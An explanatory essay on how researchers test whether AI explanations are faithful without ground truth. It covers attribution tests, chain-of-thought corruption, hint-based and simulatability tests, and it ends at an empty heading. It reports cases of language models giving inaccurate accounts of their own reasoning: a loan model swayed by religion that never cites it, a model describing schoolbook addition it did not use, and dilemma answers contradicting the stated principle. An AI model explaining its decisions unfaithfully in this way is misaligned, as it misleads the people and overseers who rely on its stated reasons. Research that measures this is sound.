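# Testing whether explanations of AI models are faithful when there is no ground truth

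## What is a faithful explanation, and what would ground truth for it be?

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached that output. A large neural network uses millions or billions of learned numbers to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal, and even the people who trained it cannot read the reasons for a particular output off those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed many methods for explaining outputs. Faithfulness matters whenever somebody uses an explanation as evidence about the model, because an unfaithful explanation can mislead them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant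 evidence and a developer who is looking for the cause of a wrong prediction.

Much of the field takes its definition of faithfulness from an opinion piece on language-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticized researchers for conflating faithfulness with plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They admit that "reasoning process" has no standard meaning for a model, so it helps to define the phrase for a simple case.

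Suppose a bank's model adds up points for each entry on a loan application and approves anyone who reaches 60. One applicant scores 45, so the model rejects her application. She would score 70 if she lived in the neighbouring postcode and every other entry stayed the same, but only 48 if instead her income rose to the average among approved applicants. The explanation she receives cites her income, although the model rejected her application because of her postcode, in the ordinary sense of "because".

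That explanation is plausible. Banks do refuse people for low income, hers is below average, and a loan officer would see nothing odd in the letter. It is also unfaithful, and the applicant will find this out if she takes a better-paid job, applies again from the same address and is refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind where the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned.

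The income explanation is partly true, because the applicant did lose 3 points for income. This is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Another is that every explanation simplifies, so every method will misdescribe the model on some input, and a strict yes-or-no standard would fail all of them. On a graded scale, "income" ranks near the bottom, "postcode" near the top, and "mostly postcode, income slightly" slightly above that. Later writers have kept both the graded view and the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does.

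Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model got the answer right. If the bank overrode the model and lent to the applicant anyway, and she defaulted, the refusal would have been the right call. The income explanation would still be unfaithful, because her default doesn't change how the model used her postcode. Low income may even have caused the default, in which case the explanation would correctly describe why she defaulted but not why the model refused her. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), distinguishes a sound argument for the answer from a description of how the model decided.

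Suppose instead that she repays every instalment. The refusal was then a mistake, and the explanation that cites the postcode faithfully describes how the model made it. That explanation will look worse to a loan officer than the one that cites income, but the bank needs it to repair the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that explanation methods must cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

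American credit law favours faithfulness here. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. In the loan case, a notice that cites income and omits the postcode therefore breaks the rule, however sensible it sounds. Shanklin and colleagues read these passages as requiring faithfulness. They add that the duty to give accurate reasons still stands, although the Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025.

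### Four forms of explanation

Explanations come in several forms, and what counts as faithful looks a little different in each.

A feature attribution assigns each of an input's *d* parts a number for its importance. In the loan case, a faithful attribution would assign −25 to the postcode and −3 to income, while an unfaithful one might assign −1 to the postcode and −20 to income. The right numbers are obvious here because the toy model only adds points. Real models combine their inputs in ways that are harder to divide into separate contributions.

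A rationale selects some parts of the input, such as "income and length of employment", as the basis of the output, without scoring them. Researchers often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few highest-scoring parts, so errors in the scores carry over into the selection.

Post-hoc text is an explanation in ordinary sentences that a system writes after the answer. Most attributions are also post-hoc, since they are computed after the output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes the model as first drawing an answer from p(answer | input), after which the explanation is drawn from p(text | input, answer). The text therefore cannot have influenced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate component learns to write such text from examples of human explanations. Such a component learns which reasons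 people give for refusing loans, for example, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the model did. Explanations that a language model writes for its own answers are not obviously better. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound right, and that most evaluations reward the same thing.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The text comes from p(text | input), and the answer from p(answer | input, text). Because the text can be part of the process that produces the answer, a chain of thought has a better initial claim to faithfulness than an explanation written afterwards. But the answer can also depend directly on the input, so the postcode can affect it even if the text discusses only income.

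Something very close to the loan case has happened in practice. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each factor they suspected, they had another language model write two versions of an application, one that played the factor up and one that removed it or played it down. A factor counted as a hidden influence if the decision flipped significantly more often in one direction than the other and the model cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only by a sentence on the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the ratio of debt to income was too high, and approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither chain of thought cited religion.

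One flipped pair is weak evidence because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the totals matter more. Across the 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Religion may not be the cause, because an automatic rewrite can change more than one factor, and the researchers rejected 42% of the candidate factors in their own quality check. Even if religion is the cause, a gap of 3.7 points is a net difference of about 93 applications out of 2,500. Religion probably didn't change the decision for most applicants, and a chain of thought that left it out may have been faithful in those cases. The experiment is good evidence that some of the explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't show which ones.

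### What a biopsy does for a medical test

Checking a test of faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning a correct verdict known independently of the test. Most of machine learning has plenty of it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) contrasts explanations with the benchmarks that drove progress elsewhere, such as ImageNet for image recognition, where every item comes with its right answer. A lender can check its model's decisions by waiting to see who defaults, but no later event reveals whether an explanation of those decisions was faithful.

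*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests, calls the test under study the index test. Researchers compare it with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. A reference standard that never errs is a gold standard. The comparison lets researchers calculate the index test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

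A British trial called PROMIS applied this scheme to prostate cancer. *PROMIS* (El-Shater Bosaily, Parker and colleagues, 2015) describes a design in which each man would have an MRI scan and the standard biopsy, which takes 10 to 12 samples under ultrasound guidance. Each man also had a much more thorough biopsy that mapped the prostate at 5-millimetre intervals. *Regional Histopathology and Prostate MRI Positivity* reports that 576 men took part, that the clinicians who performed the biopsies did not know the scan results, and that the mapping biopsy served as the trial's "ground truth". *Advances in prostate cancer imaging* reports that out of every 100 men with clinically significant cancer, the scan caught about 93 and the standard biopsy 48. Out of every 100 men without it, the scan raised a false alarm for 59 and the standard biopsy for 4.

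Without the mapping biopsy, a doctor whose patient has a positive scan and a negative standard biopsy would have two conflicting results and not know how often either test is wrong. The trial could use the mapping biopsy to determine which result was right, measure both tests' error rates, and work out what each test is suited for. The scan misses few cancers, so it suits a first round of triage, after which about one man in four might safely avoid a biopsy.

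For explanations, ground truth would supply the same three things:

- A verdict on each explanation. The bank could learn that this refusal letter, which cites income, misdescribes the model, and that the next one does not.
- An error rate for each faithfulness test, meaning any procedure that returns a verdict or score intended to show faithfulness. Suppose the bank knew that 400 of its last 1,000 explanations were unfaithful. If a test flagged 300 of those 400, and 60 of the 600 faithful ones, its sensitivity to unfaithfulness would be 75% and its specificity 90%.
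- A way to choose between tests that disagree. If one test passes the income explanation and another fails it, the bank could look up which of them errs less often on cases of this kind, or which kind of error it can better afford.

These benefits have limits even in medicine. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and the setting. Similarly, an error rate measured on one bank's model might not hold for another's. The standard also does not have to be complete. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a review of breast-cancer screening, notes that doctors cannot biopsy everyone they screen, so studies rely on biopsies of suspected cases and follow-up of the rest. Even partial ground truth like this would help greatly in testing explanations. It is not available for a large model in ordinary use,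 because nobody can observe the model's true reasons, and people who rate its explanations are rating their plausibility.

### Judging explanations and judging tests

The loan case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the explanation that cites income is faithful. The second is whether a given faithfulness test works, meaning that it tends to fail explanations like this one and pass better ones. A high score on the test is meant as evidence that the explanation is faithful. We can use that score to judge the test only if we already know whether the explanation is faithful.

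In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call the evaluation of evaluation methods "meta-evaluation" and explain the problem in three stages. First, a model makes a prediction, and the known label shows how far off it is. Next, an explanation method produces an explanation, but nobody can measure its error without the true explanation, which is missing. Finally, a test scores that explanation. Nobody can verify the score, because it depends on an explanation that nobody can verify.

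In their opening example, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, explained its predictions with three attribution methods, and scored the methods with different faithfulness tests. One method, which uses the network's gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes in each pixel), came first or last depending on the test. The method may be good and the test that ranked it last poor, or the other way round, or the tests may measure different things. We cannot tell which from the rankings alone. Sun similarly holds that, without observable ground truth, it remains unclear whether tests of written explanations measure faithfulness, mere consistency among the model's outputs, or some narrower property.

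Without ground truth, researchers can still check a test's reliability, the extent to which it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Hedström and colleagues build their framework on this. A test whose results change at random cannot be measuring much, but reliability is far from enough to show that a test works. A test that passed every refusal letter citing income and failed every other letter would give the same results on every run, and it would pass the letter in the loan case each time.

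## Why can neither people nor an answer key settle faithfulness?

Somebody who could read through the bank's refusal letters and mark the unfaithful ones would soon expose a test that passes every letter citing income. An answer key that listed the true reasons for each refusal would do the same job faster. Researchers widely hold that neither is available for a large model. Their argument has three premises:

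1. A judge of faithfulness needs some access to the model's process that does not come from the explanation.
2. People lack that access, so they can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.
3. An answer key written by people records how people solve the task, and the model may solve it in another way or get it wrong.

The need for independent access is hard to dispute, but one could argue that people have it, because anyone can download an open model and read every number in it.

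### What a loan officer can tell from the letter

Two banks could reject the applicant and send her the same letter citing her income, even though one uses the model that rejected her for her postcode and the other uses a model that looks only at income. The letter is unfaithful at the first bank and faithful at the second, but a loan officer who sees only the application, the decision and the letter has the same papers in both cases. Any verdict he reaches from them will be wrong at one of the banks. To do better, he needs something else, such as the model's formula or a chance to run the model on altered applications.

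Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) quotes Lyu and colleagues (2022) making almost the same argument.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because an answer key for some cases can show how far to trust a test on others. The men in the PROMIS trial did not need an MRI scan once they had the mapping biopsy, but having both results showed how far doctors could trust the scan in other men. Similarly, a team that spent a year working out how a model reached 50 decisions would not need explanations of those 50, but it could use them to check a faithfulness test and then apply the test to millions of other decisions. Whether such a team could succeed depends on how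 well people can come to understand a large model. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a human study of faithfulness is impossible "given our current state of LLM understanding", because nobody knows how 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers) interact to produce one prediction.

Without that understanding, a person who finds an explanation odd cannot tell what has gone wrong. Lyu and colleagues write that an implausible explanation can mean either that the model does not reason as people do or that the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a letter cites the number of vowels in the applicant's surname. The bank's model may have picked up a meaningless pattern in old loan records, in which case the letter is faithful and the bank needs to see it. Or the method that produced the letter may be broken, and the letter would seem just as absurd to the loan officer.

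Jacovi and Goldberg set out five guidelines for anyone who evaluates faithfulness:

- Say explicitly whether the evaluation concerns faithfulness or plausibility.
- Do not use people's judgement of an explanation's quality.
- Do not use human-provided gold labels, because they bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.
- Do not take it on trust that a model is "inherently interpretable". Its explanations must face the same tests as any others.
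- Do not rely on how well people perform a task with the explanation's help.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful, which justifies the guideline on task performance. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

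The guideline on inherent interpretability is more contentious. Some models consist of a selector, which picks a few words from a text, and a classifier, which receives only those words and gives the answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats the selected words as faithful by construction because the classifier had no other input. But this doesn't explain why the selector, which read the whole text, chose those words. A selector could respond to the postcode and then pass on a harmless phrase that the classifier has learned to treat as a signal to refuse.

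### What agreement with human rationales measures

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and in another, whether a source supports or refutes a claim. The marked passages look very much like an answer key, because people agree fairly well about what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement for six of the datasets, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

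DeYoung and colleagues write that a match with the human marks shows that a rationale is plausible, but does not establish that the model relied on it. They assess faithfulness separately, in part by deleting the words that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's confidence falls, which they call comprehensiveness.

Their results show that agreement with human marks can differ widely from faithfulness. They explained the same models with attention, the weights by which a network combines information from different words, and with LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Attention matched the human marks better than LIME on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness on all seven. On a dataset of common-sense questions, using the human marks as an answer key would have ranked LIME below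 random word scores, by 0.544 to 0.594 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence by 0.223 on average, against 0.072 for random words.

This does not prove that LIME is more faithful than attention, because comprehensiveness is itself a faithfulness test that needs checking. Both LIME and the test alter the input, so the test may favour LIME.

The same common-sense dataset shows why gold labels cause trouble. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the dataset's instructions asked annotators to highlight the words that justify the correct answer. But the model that DeYoung and colleagues explained with attention and LIME got only 48.7% of the questions right. For the rest, the highlighted words justify an answer that the model did not give, so a faithful explanation of the model's answer need not match them.

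A model may reach the right answer in a way that no person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model on a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a document, a question and four possible answers. The model got 65.7% of the items right. The researchers then replaced every question with an empty string, and the model chose the same answer as before on 64.0% of all items and on 68.4% of those it had originally answered correctly. In most cases where the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1.

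A person asked to mark the important words would surely mark the question, but for many of these items, an explanation that gave the question almost no weight may have been more faithful. The experiment does not quite prove this, since a model could use the question when it is present and reach the same answer another way when it is missing. But it shows that how people solve the task is a poor guide to how the model solves it.

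Ju and colleagues give human annotations some weight. Many attribution methods do not use these annotations, so if their scores resemble what people marked, the resemblance probably comes from the model. They therefore count a match as evidence for a method, but argue that a mismatch does not refute it. If a match raises the probability that a method is faithful, a mismatch must lower it, but it may lower it very little when models often solve tasks in ways that people do not. A benchmark that ranks methods by their agreement with people nevertheless counts every mismatch as an error.

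### Answer keys without people

An automatic answer key would avoid human priors, and Ju and colleagues consider two ways to get one. The more common way is to change the words an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's output changes. A large change is supposed to show that the explanation was faithful.

They object that this procedure is itself an attribution method. Leave-one-out computes a word's importance in the same way, by deleting the word and recording the change in output. A test based on deletion will therefore tend to favor explanations that resemble leave-one-out's, whether or not they are the most faithful.

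To demonstrate the problem, they compared three attribution methods on one model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes each word. Marg averages over likely replacements for it. HEDGE, which scores whole phrases, overwrites the other words in the sentence with a blank filler. The researchers then varied how the test itself altered the sentences. Higher scores are better in every column:

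| Attribution method | Test deletes high-ranked words | Test replaces high-ranked words | Test blanks out low-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each of the three methods ranks first on the test that alters the text in the way most similar to its own, so a researcher could make any of them come first by choosing the test. To pick the right test, the researcher would already have to know which kind of alteration reveals the model's process, and that is the ground truth that is missing.

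Consistency is the other candidate. If a model gives the same answer for two sentences that mean nearly the same thing, a faithful method should explain both answers similarly. Many researchers have called attribution methods unreliable because they fail this requirement. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same answer through different processes.

They used a selector and classifier of the kind described above, so they could see which words the selector passed to the classifier, and set the selector to pick a fifth of the words in each sentence. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the model's answer but changed the selection as much as possible. When they altered about 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a rewording whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. An attribution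 method that gave the same explanation for both versions would have looked reliable but misdescribed the model for at least one of them.

### Reading every number in an open model

Many models can be inspected from the inside, though much of this argument treats them as sealed boxes. All the parameters of an open-weights model are public, so anybody can run it on an input and record every activation, meaning every intermediate value on the way to the output. This gives complete access to the computation without relying on the explanation. Ju and colleagues make a related point against researchers who fool attribution methods with specially built models. They argue that a deep network is a black box because its calculation is too complicated for people to understand, not because anybody has hidden it.

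The objection is right about access, but a record of the computation is not yet a list of reasons. A large model performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word, and an accurate printout of them wouldn't help a loan applicant. Someone has to reduce it to a description short enough to read, and many such descriptions are possible.

The bank's points model is a simple example of the difficulty because we know its whole formula. Compared with the average income among approved applicants, the applicant's income lowered her score by 3 points, which was too little to affect the decision. But suppose an income in the highest band would have given her 20 more points, enough to raise her score to 65 and get her the loan. Whether her income was a reason for the refusal depends on which income we compare it with, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use.

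It is just as unclear how much an explanation may leave out. Every explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody has the data to say which models or decisions can be explained at all in concepts people understand. Parcalabescu and Frank find the same problem when language models explain their own answers. They hold that nobody can judge such explanations without looking inside the model. Even then, they say, it is unclear how much the parameters that produce the answer may differ from those that produce the explanation before the explanation stops being faithful.

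Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply better descriptions by working out what the internal parts of a network compute. Parcalabescu and Frank mention it only as future work. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, later used it to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

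Here people do have evidence about the process that is independent of the explanation, and it counts heavily against the explanation. Such exceptions to the premise that people lack access are still rare. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced the computation through a more readable substitute for part of the network, so their account is itself an explanation whose faithfulness needs testing. They tested it in part by changing activations in the original model and checking whether the output changed as their account predicted. This is much better evidence than a loan officer's opinion, but it is far from an answer key for a model in ordinary use. Sun (2026) still describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a language model's internal workings.

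### Three versions of the claim

"There is no ground truth" can mean several things. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) state that researchers have no access to the true rationale for a prediction, citing four earlier papers, including those by Jacovi and Goldberg and by Ju and colleagues. They do not say whether anyone could ever gain that access, and the papers they cite suggest different answers.

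The weakest version of the claim that there is no ground truth is that it is unavailable in practice. There are reasons for the model's output, but people do not yet know how to extract them. Parcalabescu and Frank take this view when they rule out human studies given current knowledge, and Ju and colleagues imply it when they attribute the lack of ground truth to the complexity of the model's calculation. Better tools could solve this problem, and may already have done so for a model adding 36 and 59.

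Jacovi and Goldberg come closest to saying that ground truth is unavailable in principle. If anyone able to judge an explanation would have no use for it, better tools will not remove the difficulty. They say that "for similar reasons" nobody can obtain labelled examples of faithful explanations. The in-principle claim is hard to defend, because people who do not need an explanation can still use it to check a test. The men in PROMIS, for example, did not need the scan that their biopsies helped to assess.

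On the third version, ground truth is undefined until someone makes the explanation's claim precise. Shanklin and colleagues hold this view. They call faithfulness "incompletely specified" and cite a later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg that had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". Parcalabescu and Frank's doubt about how far the parameters may differ also suggests this. Better tools would not help, because even an investigator who knew everything about the model would not know what to compare with the explanation.

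A precise claim, however, can be easy to check. Suppose the bank says that "income" in its letter means the applicant would have got the loan with the average income of approved applicants. It can run the model with that income, get a score of 48, and conclude that the letter is false. If the bank instead says it means that she would have got the loan with an income in the highest band, the same letter is true. The bank must therefore decide what its letters mean before it can test whether they are faithful.

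## How do the existing tests work, and what do they measure?

The bank could check its letter once it had decided what "income" meant. Few explanations are that precise, so the designer of a faithfulness test has to decide exactly what an explanation means. One designer might interpret it to mean that the model needed the cited words, and another that those words alone would have been enough. Most tests then change something, such as the application, the explanation or the model itself, and record whether the answer changes.

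Any of these tests can fail a faithful explanation or pass an unfaithful one. Nobody can count these errors on a large model, but we can show they are possible by imagining a model whose workings we know.

### Deleting words from the input

DeYoung and colleagues paired their comprehensiveness test with another, called sufficiency. Both apply to rationales, including those made from attributions. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, s(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted answer on the full input x, and R is the rationale:

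- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" is positive, and the rationale is "superb". If the model gives 0.85 for that word alone, sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. If it gives 0.30 for the review without the word, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.60. Neither measure has a threshold that separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, so the scores are mainly useful for ranking explanations. The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

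Comprehensiveness can wrongly fail a rationale when the input contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the review also called the directing "wonderful", and either word alone was enough for the model to output 0.90. If the model used "superb" and the rationale cites it, the rationale is right. But deleting "superb" doesn't change the output, so the rationale scores 0, the same as a rationale made of irrelevant words. Sufficiency can wrongly pass a rationale that is too long. A rationale that cites every word leaves the review unchanged, so it gets a perfect 0 even if the model used only one word.

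Deleting words also produces inputs unlike the text the model was trained on, such as the fragment "The plot drags, but the acting is" or a one-word film review. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution. The model's confidence may fall because it lost a word it relied on, or because it handles fragments badly. A rationale can therefore pass the comprehensiveness test merely because removing it breaks the grammar, or fail the sufficiency test because the model has rarely seen such a short text.

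In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested explanations by covering words instead of deleting them, to keep the sentence intact. They asked language models to list the words they needed to classify a text. In a new chat session, they gave the model the same text with those words replaced by a visible redaction mark, and allowed it to answer "unknown". The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text. However, a model that tended to answer "unknown" whenever it saw a redaction mark would pass with any list of words.

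### Changing the input and reading the explanation

Written explanations need other tests because they do not directly identify which words to delete. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) proposed two such tests, which Parcalabescu and Frank describe.

In the counterfactual-edit test, a helper model inserts words into the input to try to change the tested model's answer. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The helper needs separate training for each dataset, so Parcalabescu and Frank instead insert a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does the same.

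Suppose a loan application describes the applicant as a nurse, and the test inserts "temporary" before "nurse". The model now refuses the loan and explains that her income is insecure. This explanation may correctly describe how the insertion affected the decision, but it will fail a test that searches for the word "temporary". Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that they compare wording and not meaning. They also acknowledge that an insertion can shift the model's focus to another part of the input, so an explanation that cites that part may be correct.

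An explanation that repeats the whole application would wrongly pass, because it mentions every inserted word. Any explanation from a model whose answers never change would also wrongly pass. Parcalabescu and Frank note that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, looks faithful on tests of this kind only because it is insensitive to the edits.

The other test builds a new input from the explanation. If the stated reasons were the model's real reasons, they should be enough to produce the same answer again, so the test counts a changed answer as unfaithfulness. Many explanations that are plausible but unfaithful pass this test. For example, a model might reject an applicant because of her religion but write that her debts are too high. Given a new application containing only the statement about her debts, it would probably reject her again.

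The same test can fail a good explanation that leaves out something obvious. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model must judge whether "3! = 1x2x3" implies "3! = 2x3". It answers yes, because 1x2x3 means 2x3. In the reconstructed input, the question is whether "1x2x3 = x" implies "2x3 = x", and the model answers that x is undefined. The fault may lie in the reconstruction, which follows handwritten rules for each dataset. The test found up to 14% of explanations unfaithful on one dataset and up to 40% on another, while counterfactual edits showed no such gap on the same data.

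Turpin and colleagues (2023) designed the biasing-feature test for chains of thought. They add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably A, or worked examples in which the right answer is always A. If the model switches to A and its chain of thought does not mention the influence, the chain counts as unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment was similar, but used influences that could occur in a real application.

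Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not recognize the biasing feature, in which case we should not expect the model to report it. This is a good reason not to call the model dishonest. But the chain of thought still omits something that changed the answer, which makes it less faithful by the definition they share with Jacovi and Goldberg.

The test clearly errs when an answer changes by chance. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a forum post on experiments at the research organization Redwood Research, covers tests with hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". The experimenters counted results from correct hints only on questions that the model had got wrong without the hint. They then sampled each of these questions without the hint, five times in all, and the models got about 41% of them right at least once. When a model switches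 to the right answer on such a question, the hint may not have caused the switch, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It applies other tests, including the unlearning test described below, to chains that had failed the biasing-feature test.

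The biasing-feature test can also pass an unfaithful chain of thought, because it checks for only one influence. A chain that mentions the user's suggestion will pass even if it also claims that the dates in the question support the same answer, when the dates had no effect on that answer.

### Corrupting the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought itself. They argued that no single test could be conclusive, so they devised four:

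| Test | What the researcher does | The chain fails if | How it can wrongly fail | How it can wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same | The model can also work out the answer without the chain | The model needed more text, but not this text |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model corrects the error in a later step | The model follows the error, although it first reached its answer in another way |
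| Paraphrasing | Rewords the beginning and lets the model continue | The answer changes | The rewording changes the meaning | The model ignores the chain, so no rewording matters |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the chain with dots | The answer stays the same | The model can also work out the answer without the chain | The row of dots disrupts the model |

Paraphrasing is the only one of the four tests that a chain passes when the model's answer stays the same, so a model that ignores its chain completely will pass this test and fail the other three. GPT-2 came very close to this in Parcalabescu and Frank's main results, where at least 98% of its chains passed the paraphrasing test and at most 1% passed each of the others.

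The early answering and filler token tests are more informative together. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, note that a chain gives a model extra computation whatever its content. A model might therefore need a long chain without using its content. Such a chain would pass the early answering test, but it would fail the filler token test if the filler tokens allowed as much computation.

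The most serious cases of a test wrongly failing an explanation occur when the model does not need its chain of thought to answer. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that chains of thought improved performance only marginally in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. If the answer stays the same when the chain is altered, that is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model could have answered from the question alone. The tests measure how far the answer depends on the text, but a text can accurately describe a process without being part of it, as a witness can describe a car crash without having caused it.

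### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps a simulator, which can be a person or another model, predict the model's output. They drop the requirement that the explanation cause the answer. Zaman and Srivastava define simulatability as the simulator's accuracy when given the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy when given the input alone. An obvious problem with this definition is that an explanation ending in "so the loan should be refused" gives the output away.

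Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, get around the problem by asking about a different input. A predictor model sees an application, the decision on it and a second, similar application. It predicts the decision on the second application, once without the explanation of the first decision and once with it. The researchers then run the model under test on the second application and see which predictions were right. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

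NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 87%, NSG is 0.07/0.20, or 35%. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the predictors. The score applies to a whole set of explanations, though the researchers also call a single explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictor models predicted incorrectly after reading it.

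In one such case, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. They collected only one answer per input, so chance may have played a part, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

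The result depends heavily on the choice of the second input. Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier tests for changing only one concept at a time or for producing nonsensical inputs, such as medically inconsistent patient records. They took their second inputs from real datasets and required each to differ from the first input in at most two features.

A faithful explanation can fail the test if the second input is too different from the first. In an example from Chen and colleagues (2024), a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. The predictor must then predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation, however faithful, doesn't indicate what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

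Randomness can also lower the score. If a model gives different answers to the same question, nobody can predict all of them. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Tests that use real data can pass an unfaithful explanation. If poorer people live in particular postcodes, an explanation that cites income will help to predict the decisions of a model that uses only postcodes, because income and postcode often change together. Changing one feature at a time would reveal the error, though Mayne and colleagues have good reasons for avoiding such edits.

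To check whether any plausible explanation would help, the researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families they tested, NSG fell from 30.2–35.9% to 28.0–33.2%. They interpreted this drop of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain did not require such knowledge. The substitute explanations may still have been accurate, since models that give the same answer may weigh the same facts. A high NSG therefore shows that an explanation is informative about behaviour, but not that it came from the process that produced the answer.

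### Unlearning reasoning steps

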